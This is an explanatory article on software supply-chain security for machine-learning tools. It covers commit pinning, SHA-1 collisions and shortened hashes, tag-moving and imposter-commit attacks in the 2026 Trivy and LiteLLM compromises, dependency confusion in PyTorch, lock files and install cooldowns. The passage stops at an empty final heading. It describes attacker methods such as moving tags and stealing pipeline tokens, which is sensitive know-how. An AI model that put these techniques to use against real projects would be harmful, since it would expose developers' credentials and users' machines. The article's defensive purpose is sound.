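# Software supply-chain provenance for machine-learning tools: commit pinning, reproducible builds and signed artifacts

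## How machine-learning software gets from source code to a running program

Software supply-chain provenance is the evidence of which source code went into a piece of software, who built it, on what machine, and whether the file has changed since. It matters because developers write very little of a modern program themselves. A script that runs a language model may contain ten lines of its owner's code, with everything else downloaded from strangers as packages, build scripts, container images and files of trained parameters. The people, machines and servers that this material passes through make up the software supply chain. Anyone who can alter a file at one of those stages may be able to run code on the computers of every user downstream.

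Engineers use "artifact" for any file that somebody builds and distributes. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to code libraries, container images and AI models, and uses "build" for the step that turns input artifacts into output artifacts.

### One package, from a commit to a model file

Version 5.8.0 of Hugging Face's *Transformers*, a Python library for loading and running pretrained models, is a convenient example because its release page shows most of the steps. The developers keep the source code in a GitHub repository and track it with Git, a program that records each saved state of the code as a commit.

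Git names every commit with a hash, or digest, which is a short string of fixed length computed from an input of any size. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing a single bit gives a different one. With a sound hash function, nobody can in practice construct a second input that matches an existing digest, so the digest reliably identifies the original. Git computes the commit hash from the files, the commit message and the hash of the preceding commit, so it fixes the history as well as the current state. Transformers 5.8.0 comes from the commit whose hash begins 049d2bf1.

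Commit hashes are hard to remember, so developers attach a readable label called a tag, such as v5.8.0. A tag points to a commit, but whoever controls the repository can move it to another. A user who then asks for v5.8.0 will get different code under the same name.

When the maintainers pushed the tag to GitHub, a build pipeline started. A build pipeline consists of automated scripts and the hosted machines that run them. It tests the code, builds the release and publishes it. Here, a script called release.yml ran on one of GitHub's machines and uploaded the release to PyPI, the main Python registry, which is the public server from which users install packages.

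PyPI accepts an upload only with an API token, a secret string that a program presents in place of a password. Anyone who copies a stored token can use it to publish the project. The Transformers developers avoid storing one by using trusted publishing, in which PyPI gives a short-lived token to a named pipeline.

The pipeline uploaded two files, a source distribution and a wheel. A source distribution is an archive of the source code with a little metadata. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Package Formats* defines a wheel as a ZIP archive of exactly the files that an installer should copy. The two differ little for a library written purely in Python, since both contain readable .py files, but they differ a great deal if the package includes C, C++ or Rust. For example, the source distribution of XGBoost, a machine-learning library for decision trees, contains its C++ code, while the wheel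 contains the machine code compiled from it. If pip, Python's standard installer, finds no wheel that suits the user's computer, it downloads the source distribution and builds a wheel on that computer, with whatever build tool the package specifies.

Each wheel contains a file called RECORD, which lists the other files and their digests. Checking these digests can detect a damaged download, but not a wheel that an attacker has replaced, because the attacker can write a new RECORD to match.

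PyPI shows a digest for each upload (the one for the Transformers wheel begins e9d2cae6) and, next to it, a signed statement called an attestation. To make a public-key signature, the signer uses a pair of mathematically linked keys, keeping one private and publishing the other. The signer computes the signature from the private key and a file's digest. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature belongs to that digest and that only the holder of the private key could have made it. The attestation for the Transformers wheel links its digest to the huggingface/transformers repository, the commit 049d2bf1 and the script release.yml.

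The project's instructions tell the user to run `pip install "transformers[torch]"`. The part in square brackets adds PyTorch, the framework that does the numerical work. Pip looks up the available versions, normally picks the newest compatible one, reads the list of packages it needs, and repeats these steps for each of them. Packages that the user names are direct dependencies, and the additional packages that those require are transitive dependencies.

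Many teams download a container image, which bundles a program with the system libraries and packages it needs, and add their own code on top instead of installing packages one by one. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that an image may build on a chain of older images and include packages from several registries, so no single file lists everything in it. When NVIDIA updates one of its ready-made base images, the training jobs and model servers that inherit from it change together.

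The last download happens after the program has started. The introductory example for Transformers loads a model by name, Qwen/Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the library downloads the file from Hugging Face's model hub, a site that hosts models and datasets, and keeps a copy. Neither this example nor the install command specifies a version, so a user who follows both gets whatever model and library the two servers offer under those names that day.

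### Six points of attack

An attacker can interfere at six points along the route from source code to running program. *Supply chain threats*, a page of the Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) specification, gives a known example of an attack at four of them.

- The source repository: an attacker compromised the Git server of the programming language PHP and inserted two malicious commits.
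- The dependencies: an attacker who controlled a harmless-looking package used by event-stream, a JavaScript library, published a malicious version of it with no matching change in its source code.
- The build machine: intruders at the software company SolarWinds planted a program on the build platform that added malicious behaviour during each build.
- The publishing account: in March 2026 attackers with an exposed API token published credential-stealing releases of litellm, a library for calling language models, as PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes.
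- The registry or download: a researcher ran mirrors of several popular package registries and could have served malicious packages from them.
- The model file: in February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face that, according to Cesarano and Monperrus, ran an attacker's code on any machine that loaded them.

A single incident can involve several of these. The litellm token leaked through Trivy, a security scanner the project depended on, and everyone whose software uses litellm ended up with a bad dependency.

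Two threats on SLSA's list fall outside all six. A producer may write and openly publish malicious software, and a user may install an impostor whose name resembles that of the package they wanted. SLSA does not directly address these threats because neither involves tampering with a file.

### What is particular to machine learning

The obvious difference is size, which Cesarano and Monperrus, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, have measured. They assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects that together could take an AI system from data collection to a running service. For each role in such a system (training orchestrator, vector store, model registry and so on), they had a language model propose candidates and kept only those whose use in production was documented by a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog. They then pinned each project to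 a released version and used the package managers of six ecosystems, including PyPI, to resolve its dependencies.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Projects chosen | 48 |
| Dependencies that they declare | 4,664 |
| Packages after full resolution | 11,508 |
| Lines of code in the 48 projects | 82.6 million |
| Lines of code that the dependencies add | 309 million |
| Total | about 392 million |

For every line of code in a project that someone chose, nearly four more come in through dependencies that no one chose. The figure describes a composite, and a researcher who runs one model on one computer installs only a small part of it. About 51 million of the 82.6 million lines belong to shared infrastructure, such as containers and monitoring, that ordinary web services also need. The total also counts lines on disk, not all of which run.

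The count is too low in other respects. For C and C++ components, it includes only the direct dependencies listed in the build files, not the transitive ones. It also omits anything a program loads only while running, including GPU drivers. These are the layers where machine learning relies most on code that users cannot read.

Some machine-learning dependency trees are very deep, but the average one is not. Across 378,573 packages on PyPI, *PyPitfall* (2025) found an average of 2.6 direct dependencies and 129.6 transitive ones, counting a package again each time it recurs. The average depth was 2.3 levels and the maximum was 23. In *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025) studied 13,486 packages related to language models, starting with those that depend on nothing else in the set and tracing everything built on top of them. The median tree held two packages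 and the largest held 5,205. Depth on PyPI reached nine levels when they counted only the latest version of each package, though their graph omits general-purpose packages and so understates what a user installs. Dependencies are also concentrated on certain packages. More than 1,300 other packages depend on Transformers, and a malicious release of it could reach all of them.

Much of the computationally intensive code arrives already compiled, in Python packages called wheels. These wheels hold machine code for a particular processor and operating system, and those that use an NVIDIA GPU also rely on CUDA, NVIDIA's software for general computation on its GPUs. Reading every line of the public repository does not show whether the machine code in a wheel was compiled from those lines. The reader has to rely on the build machine, or on someone who repeats the build, to establish that.

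Research code often does not record which packages it needs. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the repositories of 52 open-source language models, which together import 388 third-party packages. Only 30 of the repositories (33 by another count in the same paper) had a file listing dependencies. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues, 2026) assessed 380 repositories for published medical prediction models and found that 37.6% specified their dependencies and 21.6% put any constraint on versions. A language model graded the repositories and matched human reviewers imperfectly, scoring 0.83 out of 1 on a test set, so the percentages are approximate. The field as a whole probably does worse, because the sample is limited to authors who shared code, and only 12.2% of the 3,967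 papers did.

Published packages also tend to specify their dependencies loosely. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on litellm, of which 2,054, or 88%, had version rules that admitted the malicious releases. A companion page, *Have you been pwned?*, classes 1,671 of them as unpinned. For libraries this is partly deliberate, since two libraries that require different exact versions of a third cannot share one installation. The person who assembles the final program then has to fix the exact version.

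Model files are the hardest to examine. A model consists largely of learned numbers, and Cesarano and Monperrus stress that, unlike a script or a container recipe, it does not reveal its behaviour when inspected. They also argue that even a correct digest gives a user no information about how the training went. Some model formats can carry program code that runs on loading, which is how the hundred malicious models on Hugging Face worked.

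### Integrity, origin and safety

Three different claims hide in the statement that a piece of software is "verified". Integrity means that the file is unchanged. Origin means knowing who made the file and from what. Safety means that the file does no harm when it runs. Pinning, signing, provenance records and independent rebuilding establish integrity and origin; none of them establishes safety. (SLSA uses "integrity" more broadly, so that it takes in whether a package was built from the right sources, which counts as origin here.)

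A digest lets a user verify a file's integrity, provided the user got the digest from somewhere the attacker does not control. Verifying the file's origin requires a signature or a provenance record. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* gives the example of a file called sampleproject-4.0.0.tar.gz with an attestation from the repository pypa/sampleproject. The attestation proves that the file came from that identity unmodified, but the user must decide whether pypa/sampleproject deserves trust. Once users have accepted that identity, they can automatically detect whether the next release comes from a different one or has no attestation. GitHub's *Artifact attestations* similarly warns that an attestation links an artifact to its source code and build instructions but does not guarantee that the artifact is secure.

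The developers of StarCoder, a model that writes program code, pinned Transformers to version 4.28.1, and Liu and colleagues found known vulnerabilities in that version. They found the same for 18 of the 22 Transformers versions that the language-model repositories specified. Even with no attacker involved, someone who installed StarCoder's pinned version from PyPI could have received the right file from the right project and still had the vulnerabilities.

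## Pinning source code and build scripts to an exact commit

Pinning source code means requesting it by commit hash instead of by tag, since a project can move its tags to different commits. The same method works for build pipeline scripts, which are also stored in Git repositories and often run with access to the passwords and tokens a project needs to publish its releases.

### How Git computes a commit hash

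Git hashes the contents of each file together with a short header giving the type and length. For each directory, it then hashes a list of the entries, which gives the name, file mode and hash of each. A subdirectory is listed in its parent directory by its own hash, so the hash of the top directory, called the root tree, depends on every file in the project.

A commit is a short text that contains the hash of the root tree, the hash of the preceding commit (its parent), the names of the author and the committer with the time for each, and a message. A commit that merges two lines of work has two parents, and the first commit in a repository has none. Git hashes this text to get the commit hash, which for an ordinary commit is

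$c_n = H(t_n,\ c_{n-1},\ m_n)$

where $H$ is the hash function, $t_n$ the hash of the root tree, $c_{n-1}$ the parent's hash, and $m_n$ the names, times and message.

Each commit's hash depends on its parent's hash, so the newest hash fixes the whole history. If someone alters one line of a file as it stood a hundred commits ago, the hashes change for that file, the directory above it, the commit that contains it and each of the hundred commits after that, including the newest.

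A commit hash does not verify the author name or date recorded in the commit. Git takes both from the computer of whoever makes the commit, and that person can set them to anything.

A repository can also include another repository as a submodule, as PyTorch does with several third-party libraries. Git records the submodule's commit hash in the outer repository's directory listing, so pinning the outer repository to a commit also pins the submodule.

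### SHA-1 and shortened hashes

Most Git repositories use the hash function SHA-1, which produces 160-bit digests, written as 40 hexadecimal digits. In 2017 researchers at CWI in Amsterdam and at Google produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest. This took about 2^63 hash computations, compared with about 2^80 for a brute-force search. In 2020 the cryptographers Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin demonstrated a more dangerous collision with similar effort. They could start with two different texts of their choice and compute endings that made the digests match.

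Known collision attacks on SHA-1 require the attacker to prepare both files. To replace an honest developer's existing commit, an attacker would have to match its existing hash, and there is no known practical way to do that. The realistic danger is a contributor who prepares two files with the same hash, gets the harmless one accepted into a project, and later serves the other. Since version 2.13, released in 2017, Git has checked files for the traces that known collision methods leave and rejected any file that shows them. GitHub introduced the same check that year.

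Git has supported repositories that use SHA-256, which produces longer hashes and is so far unbroken, since 2020, and its developers chose it as the default for new repositories in version 3.0. The move is slow because hosting sites, development tools and existing pins in build scripts must also change. The commit hashes that Trivy and LiteLLM gave their users in 2026 still had 40 digits, the length of a SHA-1 hash.

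Shortened hashes are a much more immediate problem. Git lets people refer to a commit by its first few digits, such as 049d2bf1 for the Transformers release. But eight digits allow only about 4.3 billion values, so an attacker can vary a commit's message until its first eight digits match the pinned commit's. An ordinary computer can do this in minutes. GitHub Actions has not supported shortened hashes since 2021, so a pin there needs all 40 digits.

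### What a moved tag fetches

A branch is a name for the latest commit on one line of work, and Git moves it forward with every new commit. A tag is supposed to keep pointing to the same commit, but Git stores it in much the same way, as a name paired with a hash, and anyone with sufficient write access to the repository can overwrite that hash with a force push. Users who rely on the tag get no notice.

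The consequences are worst in build pipelines. On GitHub Actions, GitHub's own pipeline service, a developer lists the steps of a pipeline in a file, and a step can call a ready-made script, known as an action, from somebody else's repository. For example, the makers of Trivy, the security scanner, offer an action called trivy-action that scans a project for known vulnerabilities. A developer can call it by tag or by full commit hash:

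```
uses: aquasecurity/trivy-action@0.34.2
uses: aquasecurity/trivy-action@57a97c7e7821a5776cebc9bb87c984fa69cba8f1
```

The hash in the second line belongs to the next version, 0.35.0. Each time the pipeline runs, GitHub looks up the commit that the tag in the first line currently points to. An attacker moved the tag at about 17:43 UTC on 19 March 2026.

| The step refers to | It fetched before the move | It fetched after the move |
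|---|---|---|
| Tag 0.34.2 | The developers' own commit | ddb9da44, a malicious commit |
| Full hash 57a97c7e… | 57a97c7e | 57a97c7e |

Every pipeline with the first line now ran different code, although nobody had edited a pipeline file. About half of the 204 lines in the replacement script searched the build machine for passwords and tokens and sent them away, according to *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) by Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy. The remaining lines ran the normal scan, so the user saw the expected output.

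### The attack on Trivy, March 2026

The attack had begun three weeks earlier, in late February, when someone exploited a misconfigured pipeline in Trivy's repository and took a privileged access token. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) explains that the pipeline used the repository's own privileges to run code that outsiders had proposed. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at once. An attacker with a token that still worked could have used it to read the new credentials.

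On 19 March the attacker moved the tags of trivy-action and all seven tags of setup-trivy, an action that installs the scanner, and published a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4.

Reports disagree about the number of trivy-action tags. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* gives 75 of 76, while Aqua Security's timeline and GitHub's official advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), give 76 of 77. Aqua Security's report also includes the figure of 75, but in passages credited to another security company, Socket. The better figure is 76 of 77, because Aqua Security owns the repository and is best placed to count its tags.

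The attacker gave each malicious commit the author, dates and message of the commit it replaced, so anyone skimming the log would have seen familiar entries. But the hashes could not match, and a commit dated 2021 had a parent dated March 2026. The copies also lacked the signatures that GitHub had added to the originals when the developers merged them.

A full commit hash is not always enough, as the compromise of Trivy 0.69.4 shows. The attacker committed a change to Trivy's release script so that the step that downloads the source code called actions/checkout, an action GitHub maintains, at commit 70379aad. That hash pointed to an "imposter commit", which was never part of the real history of actions/checkout. It fetched malicious source files, which the pipeline then compiled into the scanner.

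Imposter commits are possible because GitHub stores a repository together with its forks, the copies that any user can make. A commit pushed to a fork can be fetched under the original repository's name. GitHub shows a warning on such a commit's web page, beginning "This commit does not belong to any branch on this repository", and StepSecurity saw it on the malicious trivy-action commits. Pipelines still run the commit, so before accepting a new pin, a reviewer has to check that the commit is on a branch or release of the project named in the pin.

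The Trivy team removed the malicious scanner after about three hours, the setup-trivy tags after about four, and the trivy-action tags after about twelve. Three days later the attacker used stolen Docker Hub credentials to upload two more malicious versions, 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, as container images that had no source tag or GitHub release.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy to scan its own code, and the attacker next used LiteLLM's publishing credentials. Whether a commit pin would have protected LiteLLM depends on how the pipeline fetched Trivy, and the published accounts contradict each other on this. Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* attributes the compromise to a movable tag. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes an installation through apt, the Linux package installer, but then attributes the credential theft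 to a "compromised action" on a GitHub machine.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), wrote that everything ran on CircleCI, a pipeline service separate from GitHub Actions, and that the scanning step had an "unpinned Trivy dependency". The configuration supports their account. Boost Security found a line that installed Trivy through apt without a version number, and no reference to trivy-action in any of the project's GitHub pipelines. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko found the same unversioned command in the scanning script.

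So the attacker did not get in through the moved tags, and pinning every GitHub action LiteLLM used would not have prevented the theft. Installing a specific version of the Trivy package and checking it against a digest would have helped, as would keeping the credentials away from the scanner. Dholakia and Jaff acknowledge that all steps shared one environment, where the PyPI, GitHub and Docker release credentials were available as stored secrets. Boost Security counted more than 230 secrets that the scanning job could access.

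The link between the malicious Trivy scanner and the stolen PyPI token is still unproven. Boost Security examined a sample of the CircleCI runs from 19 to 24 March and found that apt had installed the clean version, 0.69.3, in each of them. It therefore suspected that the malicious scanner had arrived as a direct download or a container image. However, GitHub's advisory lists apt packages of 0.69.4 among the malicious files, and these were available for about three hours, so a run outside the sample could have installed one. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026) noted in August 2026 that nobody had published the record of the job that ran the scanner, the stolen token's identity or the login to PyPI. LiteLLM's founders and PyPI both attribute the token's exposure to Trivy, though the founders call their account a "present understanding".

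LiteLLM 1.82.7 appeared on PyPI on 24 March at 10:39 UTC, and 1.82.8 followed soon after. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran when a program imported LiteLLM's proxy module. Version 1.82.8 added a file that runs whenever Python starts, so any Python program on the machine would trigger the malicious code, even one that never used LiteLLM.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious packages were online for about 40 minutes. PyPI, which took them down, measured 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and counted over 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure fits the other evidence better, since PyPI received its first user report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. The attacker also controlled the GitHub account of LiteLLM's chief executive and used it at 12:49 to close a public warning that a researcher had opened an hour earlier.

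The attacker uploaded both packages directly to PyPI and did not change the source repository's main branch. People who installed LiteLLM from the repository got clean code, whether or not they pinned a commit, while those who installed it from PyPI by name alone did not. Pinning a commit protects people who fetch that commit, but not people who download a package supposedly built from it, unless separate evidence links the package to the commit.

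### The precedent: tj-actions, March 2025

A year earlier, an attacker had used the same method on tj-actions/changed-files, an action that more than 23,000 repositories used to list the files a proposed change touches. The attacker moved nearly all of its version tags to one malicious commit, which copied secrets from the build machine's memory into the pipeline's log. Anyone could read those logs on public repositories. Investigators connected the attack to another action, reviewdog/action-setup, where someone had moved a tag a few days earlier.

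Pipelines that had pinned tj-actions to an earlier commit kept running the old code. A year later, the Trivy attack worked because many pipelines still referred to actions by tag.

### What a pin leaves open

A pinned action may call another action that is not pinned. Until 9 April 2025, trivy-action called setup-trivy by a movable tag. A pipeline that pinned trivy-action to a commit from before that date therefore fetched the malicious setup-trivy if it ran during the four-hour window, even though the pinned commit itself was clean. The commit hash fixes the text of the call but not the code that the call fetches. With a Git submodule, by contrast, the outer commit's hash covers the inner commit's hash, so pinning the outer commit also fixes the submodule's code.

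The same goes for anything a script downloads while it runs. Trivy-action lets users choose which version of the scanner to install, and a user who chose "latest" could pin the action to a safe commit and still get the malicious scanner during the three hours it was online. The missing control is a digest for the downloaded file. After the attack, LiteLLM changed its script to download Trivy 0.69.3 by version number, but the lines that Korolevski and Polkovnychenko reproduce contain no digest. The script therefore still relies on GitHub to keep serving the same file under that name.

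A pin can also preserve malicious code. Anyone who copied the hash behind tag 0.34.2 on the evening of 19 March pinned the malware, and would have kept requesting it after the Trivy team repaired the tags. A pin does not help if a maintainer's own pipeline produces the malicious release, as LiteLLM's did in October 2026.

A pinned step does not receive security updates until somebody changes the hash. With the April 2025 change to trivy-action, for example, the users with the oldest pins were the ones exposed. Update tools such as Dependabot and Renovate can propose a new hash when a project publishes a release, but the reviewer sees one 40-digit string replace another, which does not show whether the new commit belongs to the project or is an imposter. Pinning works well if someone checks what is behind the new hash. Otherwise, it mostly delays when users receive whatever the project publishes.

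### Immutable releases and pinning rules

GitHub has two controls that reduce the dependence on individual care. The first, immutable releases, has been generally available since October 2025 and locks a release's tag and attached files from the moment of publication. The Trivy team enabled it for trivy-action on 4 March 2026. The only release published under it before the attack was 0.35.0, the one tag the attacker did not move. GitHub's advisory attributes this to the feature. Aqua Security's report also reproduces another explanation, that the tag already pointed to the commit on which the attacker built the forgeries, so moving it risked drawing attention to the newest release. Both explanations may be true, but the lock would have prevented the move in any case.

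The lock applies only from publication, so the "Immutable" badge is evidence only that a release has not changed since someone, possibly an attacker, published it. During the attack, GitHub showed the badge next to the malicious tags. Aqua Security thinks the attacker may have moved the tags first and then published immutable releases from them, which would have frozen the malicious versions. The Trivy team could delete those tags but could not reuse their names, so it published replacements with a "v" in front, such as v0.34.0.

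Since August 2025, an organisation on GitHub can also require a full commit hash for every action, so that a pipeline fails if it calls an action by tag. This rule does not cover reusable workflows, which are whole pipelines that other pipelines can call, so these can still be called by tag. The rule protects only organisations whose administrators have turned it on.

Adoption is uneven, even among developers of security tools. One of Trivy's own actions called another by tag until April 2025, and LiteLLM pinned its GitHub actions only after the theft. In the following days, LiteLLM was still pinning its CircleCI dependencies, and it added zizmor, a program that checks pipeline files for unpinned actions. The Apache Software Foundation's *Initial Report on Trivy Security Incident* (2026) describes a stricter response. The foundation disabled a whole class of outside actions that it had previously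 allowed, although only a few of its projects used the Trivy action.

CloudSEK estimates that the Trivy attack potentially exposed about 434,000 pipelines across more than 2,500 organisations. It does not claim that all of them ran the malicious code or lost credentials, and the figure is not a count of unpinned pipelines. The figure gives an idea of how many pipelines can depend on one scanner, and how many an attacker could reach by moving a few dozen tags.

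## Lock files, hashes and waiting periods for dependencies

The people who received the malicious LiteLLM releases in March 2026 were installing LiteLLM or another package that depends on it, and the installer chose the version. A project can restrict that choice with a lock file, digests that the installer checks, and a rule against very new releases.

### How an installer chooses versions

A project normally lists its dependencies with version ranges. Many packages follow semantic versioning, in which developers raise the first part of the version number for incompatible changes, the second for new features and the third for bug fixes. A project that works with LiteLLM 1.80 might therefore require `litellm>=1.80,<2` and accept every release up to the next incompatible one. Developers say such a dependency "floats". A pinned dependency names a single version, as in `litellm==1.82.6`.

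Pip picks the newest release in the range and does the same for that release's dependencies, so it has more ranges to satisfy with every package it adds. If two packages need incompatible versions of a third, pip tries older releases of one of them until it has one version of each package that fits every range. The main JavaScript installer, npm, can avoid some of these conflicts by installing two versions of a package side by side.

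Unless the project has recorded an earlier result, pip repeats this work on every new machine with whatever the registry offers at that moment. The range above would have given these results:

| When the command ran | Version installed |
|---|---|
| 23 March 2026 | 1.82.6 |
| 24 March, 10:40 UTC | 1.82.7 (malicious) |
| 24 March, noon UTC | 1.82.8 (malicious) |
| 25 March | 1.82.6 |

The project's own files were the same in all four cases.

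### A lock entry and a hash-checked installation

Pinning only the packages that a project names leaves the rest open. As *Maven-Lockfile* (2025) explains for Java projects, each of those packages may still request its own dependencies by range. A lock file covers them all. The developer runs a locking tool, which resolves every range once and writes down each direct and transitive package with its exact version and the digests of its files. In the format that pip reads, the entry for Transformers 5.8.0 looks like this, with the digest cut short:

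```
transformers==5.8.0 \
    --hash=sha256:e9d2cae6…
```

A complete entry usually has a digest for each file in the release. For a compiled package such as PyTorch, that can mean dozens, because each platform and Python version has its own wheel. Installation then goes as follows:

1. Pip finds a digest on at least one line and switches to hash-checking mode, in which every package must have an exact version and a digest.
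2. Pip downloads a file, computes its SHA-256 digest and compares it with those in the entry. If none matches, pip stops before running any code from the file.
3. Pip reads the package's dependencies. If the package requires another one that the list lacks, pip stops again, because it would otherwise have to choose a version itself.
4. Once every file has passed, pip installs them all.

Another Python installer, uv, keeps the same information in its own file, uv.lock. The command `uv sync --locked` installs from that file and fails if it no longer matches the project's declared dependencies. Since 2025 Python has also had a standard format, pylock.toml, so that one tool can install from a lock file that another tool wrote. Pip can write this format with `pip lock`. When Willison (2026), a software developer, locked just two packages and their dependencies, he got a 519-line file. Pip has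 been able to install from such files since version 26.1 in April 2026, although PyPA's *Announcement* of that release warns that the feature is experimental and may change or disappear. (PyPA, the Python Packaging Authority, is the group that maintains pip.)

Like a commit pin, a lock file can preserve malicious code. Anyone who ran a locking tool at noon on 24 March would have recorded the digest of the malicious LiteLLM wheel. Hash checking also misses build tools. If the locked file is a source distribution, pip normally downloads the package's build tools, which can be specified as version ranges. Nesbitt (2026), in *Unfinished Work in Package Security*, points out that this build code runs with all the permissions of the user running pip. The option `--only-binary :all:` avoids the problem by making pip refuse source distributions.

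Container images can also be pinned by hash. A reference that ends in `@sha256:` and a digest always identifies the same image, whereas a tag such as `python:3.13` can be moved to a different one. The digest covers the image's manifest, a short file that lists the digests of the image's layers, so the container software can check each layer as it downloads. LiteLLM reported that the March attack did not affect users of its official Docker image because that image had pinned dependencies. Pinning only the base image by digest would not have been enough, because an ordinary `pip install` in the build instructions resolves the version ranges again at every build.

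### Why a list of versions is not enough

Many Python projects record their environment with `pip freeze`, which prints every installed package and its version, including transitive dependencies. Installing from that list would have kept a project on LiteLLM 1.82.6 throughout the attack. But PyPI warns that the output is not a lock file, because it contains no digests.

The digests matter because a version number refers to a set of files, and that set can grow. PyPI does not let anyone replace a file under the same name, but a project can add files to an existing release, such as a wheel for a platform that had none. Someone with a stolen publishing token could add a malicious wheel to a release from last year, and pip would prefer it to the source distribution it had been using on that platform. A version pin would still allow the new file, but hash-checking mode would reject it. In July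 2026 PyPI began to refuse new files for releases older than 14 days, according to SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026), but an attacker could still add files to newer releases. Nobody had confirmed an attack of this kind on PyPI at the time.

A version number also does not identify the server that supplied the file, and attackers have exploited that gap.

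### One name on two indexes

An organisation can run its own package index alongside PyPI and tell pip to use both. In a dependency confusion attack, someone publishes a package on the public index under the same name as one of the organisation's private packages, and pip fetches the public one instead.

This happened to PyTorch in December 2022. The project published nightly builds, automatic daily builds of its newest code, on its own index. These builds depended on torchtriton, a package that existed only on that index until somebody uploaded a package with the same name to PyPI. People who installed the Linux nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December received the PyPI version.

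The malicious package collected environment variables, SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, and sent them out in encrypted DNS queries. PyTorch noted that this code ran only when a program imported the triton module, which PyTorch does not do by default. The attack did not affect users of the stable releases.

When a user adds an index with the option `--extra-index-url`, pip pools the files from all its indexes and takes the highest version that fits, whichever index it comes from. PyTorch explained the mix-up by saying that PyPI takes precedence over other indexes. That is not strictly correct, but the outcome is the same because a stranger who registers the name can also choose the version number. A lock file with digests would have stopped the installation, since the file on PyPI could not have matched the digest of PyTorch's own package.

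PyTorch renamed the dependency to pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package under the new name on PyPI so nobody else could take it. It also removed the affected nightly builds. Its install command now has pip use only PyTorch's index, which holds copies of the other packages PyTorch needs.

Some installers have changed more than others. The Hacker News' *PyTorch Machine Learning Framework Compromised with Malicious Dependency* (2023) reported that npm and other package managers had begun to give private versions priority. By default, uv searches the indexes in order and stops at the first one that has the package, and a project can also tie a package to a particular index. Pip's documentation describes `--extra-index-url` as unsafe for private packages, but users have to take the precaution themselves.

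### The LiteLLM releases in numbers

PyPI used the LiteLLM attack to estimate how many installs are unpinned. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week, or about 1,700 a minute. That makes about 258,000 installs in the 152 minutes before the quarantine, of which the 119,000 malicious downloads are a little under half:

$\dfrac{119{,}000}{152 \times 1{,}700} \approx 0.46$

The two ends of the weekly range put the share of installs that simply fetched the newest version at 53% and 39%, which PyPI rounds to between 40 and 50%.

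The true share may be lower. The calculation assumes that the attack fell in an average part of the week, but it took place on a Tuesday during European working hours. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* gives about 3.4 million downloads for a single day around the attack. At that rate, the malicious versions would have made up a third of installs. Some of the 119,000 downloads probably also came from mirrors and security scanners, which fetch every new release.

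Even so, the estimate is well below the 88% of dependent packages whose version rules admitted the malicious releases. Lock files probably explain much of the difference, because an application with a lock file keeps its old version of LiteLLM even when the packages it depends on allow newer ones.

LiteLLM's shorter window of 40 minutes would require nearly 3,000 malicious downloads a minute, which is more than the package's total usual traffic, even at Trend Micro's higher rate.

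### What a three-day wait would have done

A waiting period, or cooldown, makes the installer ignore any release younger than a set age. PyPI records when it received each file, and the installer drops the files that are too new before it starts resolving versions. Users can set a three-day cooldown with one line in the configuration file of uv or pip:

```
exclude-newer = "P3D"        (uv)
uploaded-prior-to = P3D      (pip 26.1 or later)
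```

With either setting, a user who installed LiteLLM during the attack would have received 1.82.6 or an older version. PyPI quarantined the malicious files when they were about two and a half hours old, 69 and a half hours before the wait would have ended. The wait would also have blocked the malicious releases of telnyx, a package that the same campaign attacked days later. PyPI quarantined those releases after 3 hours 42 minutes.

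Other attacks on popular packages have been similarly short. William Woodruff, a security engineer who popularised cooldowns in November 2025, examined ten prominent attacks, eight of which had a window of less than a week (Nesbitt, 2026, *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*). GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reviews 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026 and concludes that waiting could have filtered out most of them. In the largest of these by downloads, attackers compromised chalk, debug and other npm packages with more than 2 billion combined weekly downloads, and the malicious versions lasted about two hours.

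These samples include only attacks that people noticed, and they lean towards popular packages, where attacks tend to be noticed quickly. Less popular packages can stay malicious for years. *CHASE* (2026) mentions one on PyPI that stole Amazon cloud credentials from March 2021 until November 2024 and had 37,100 downloads. GitHub adds that a cooldown does little against malicious code that lies dormant, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system. It works best when an attacker hijacks a well-known package and wants quick results, as in the LiteLLM case.

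A cooldown also works only if the installer supports the setting. In May 2026, a contributor to Nx, a set of build tools for JavaScript, installed a malicious dependency that was 77 minutes old, although the repository had a seven-day cooldown. According to *Unfinished Work in Package Security*, the project had pinned a version of the installer pnpm that was too old to support the setting and ignored it. Credentials stolen in the attack contributed to a malicious release of an Nx extension a week later. The latest major versions of npm and pnpm report an error for settings they do not recognise (Nesbitt, 2026, *Package Manager Trends*).

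Few projects adopted cooldowns while they were optional. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot, GitHub's update tool. Between July 2025 and April 2026, 135 of them (9%) turned on its cooldown. Among the adopters that set a general delay, 64% chose seven days, and hardly any set separate delays for different kinds of update. In July 2026 GitHub made a three-day cooldown the default, which probably increased adoption more than offering it as an option had.

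### The case against pinning

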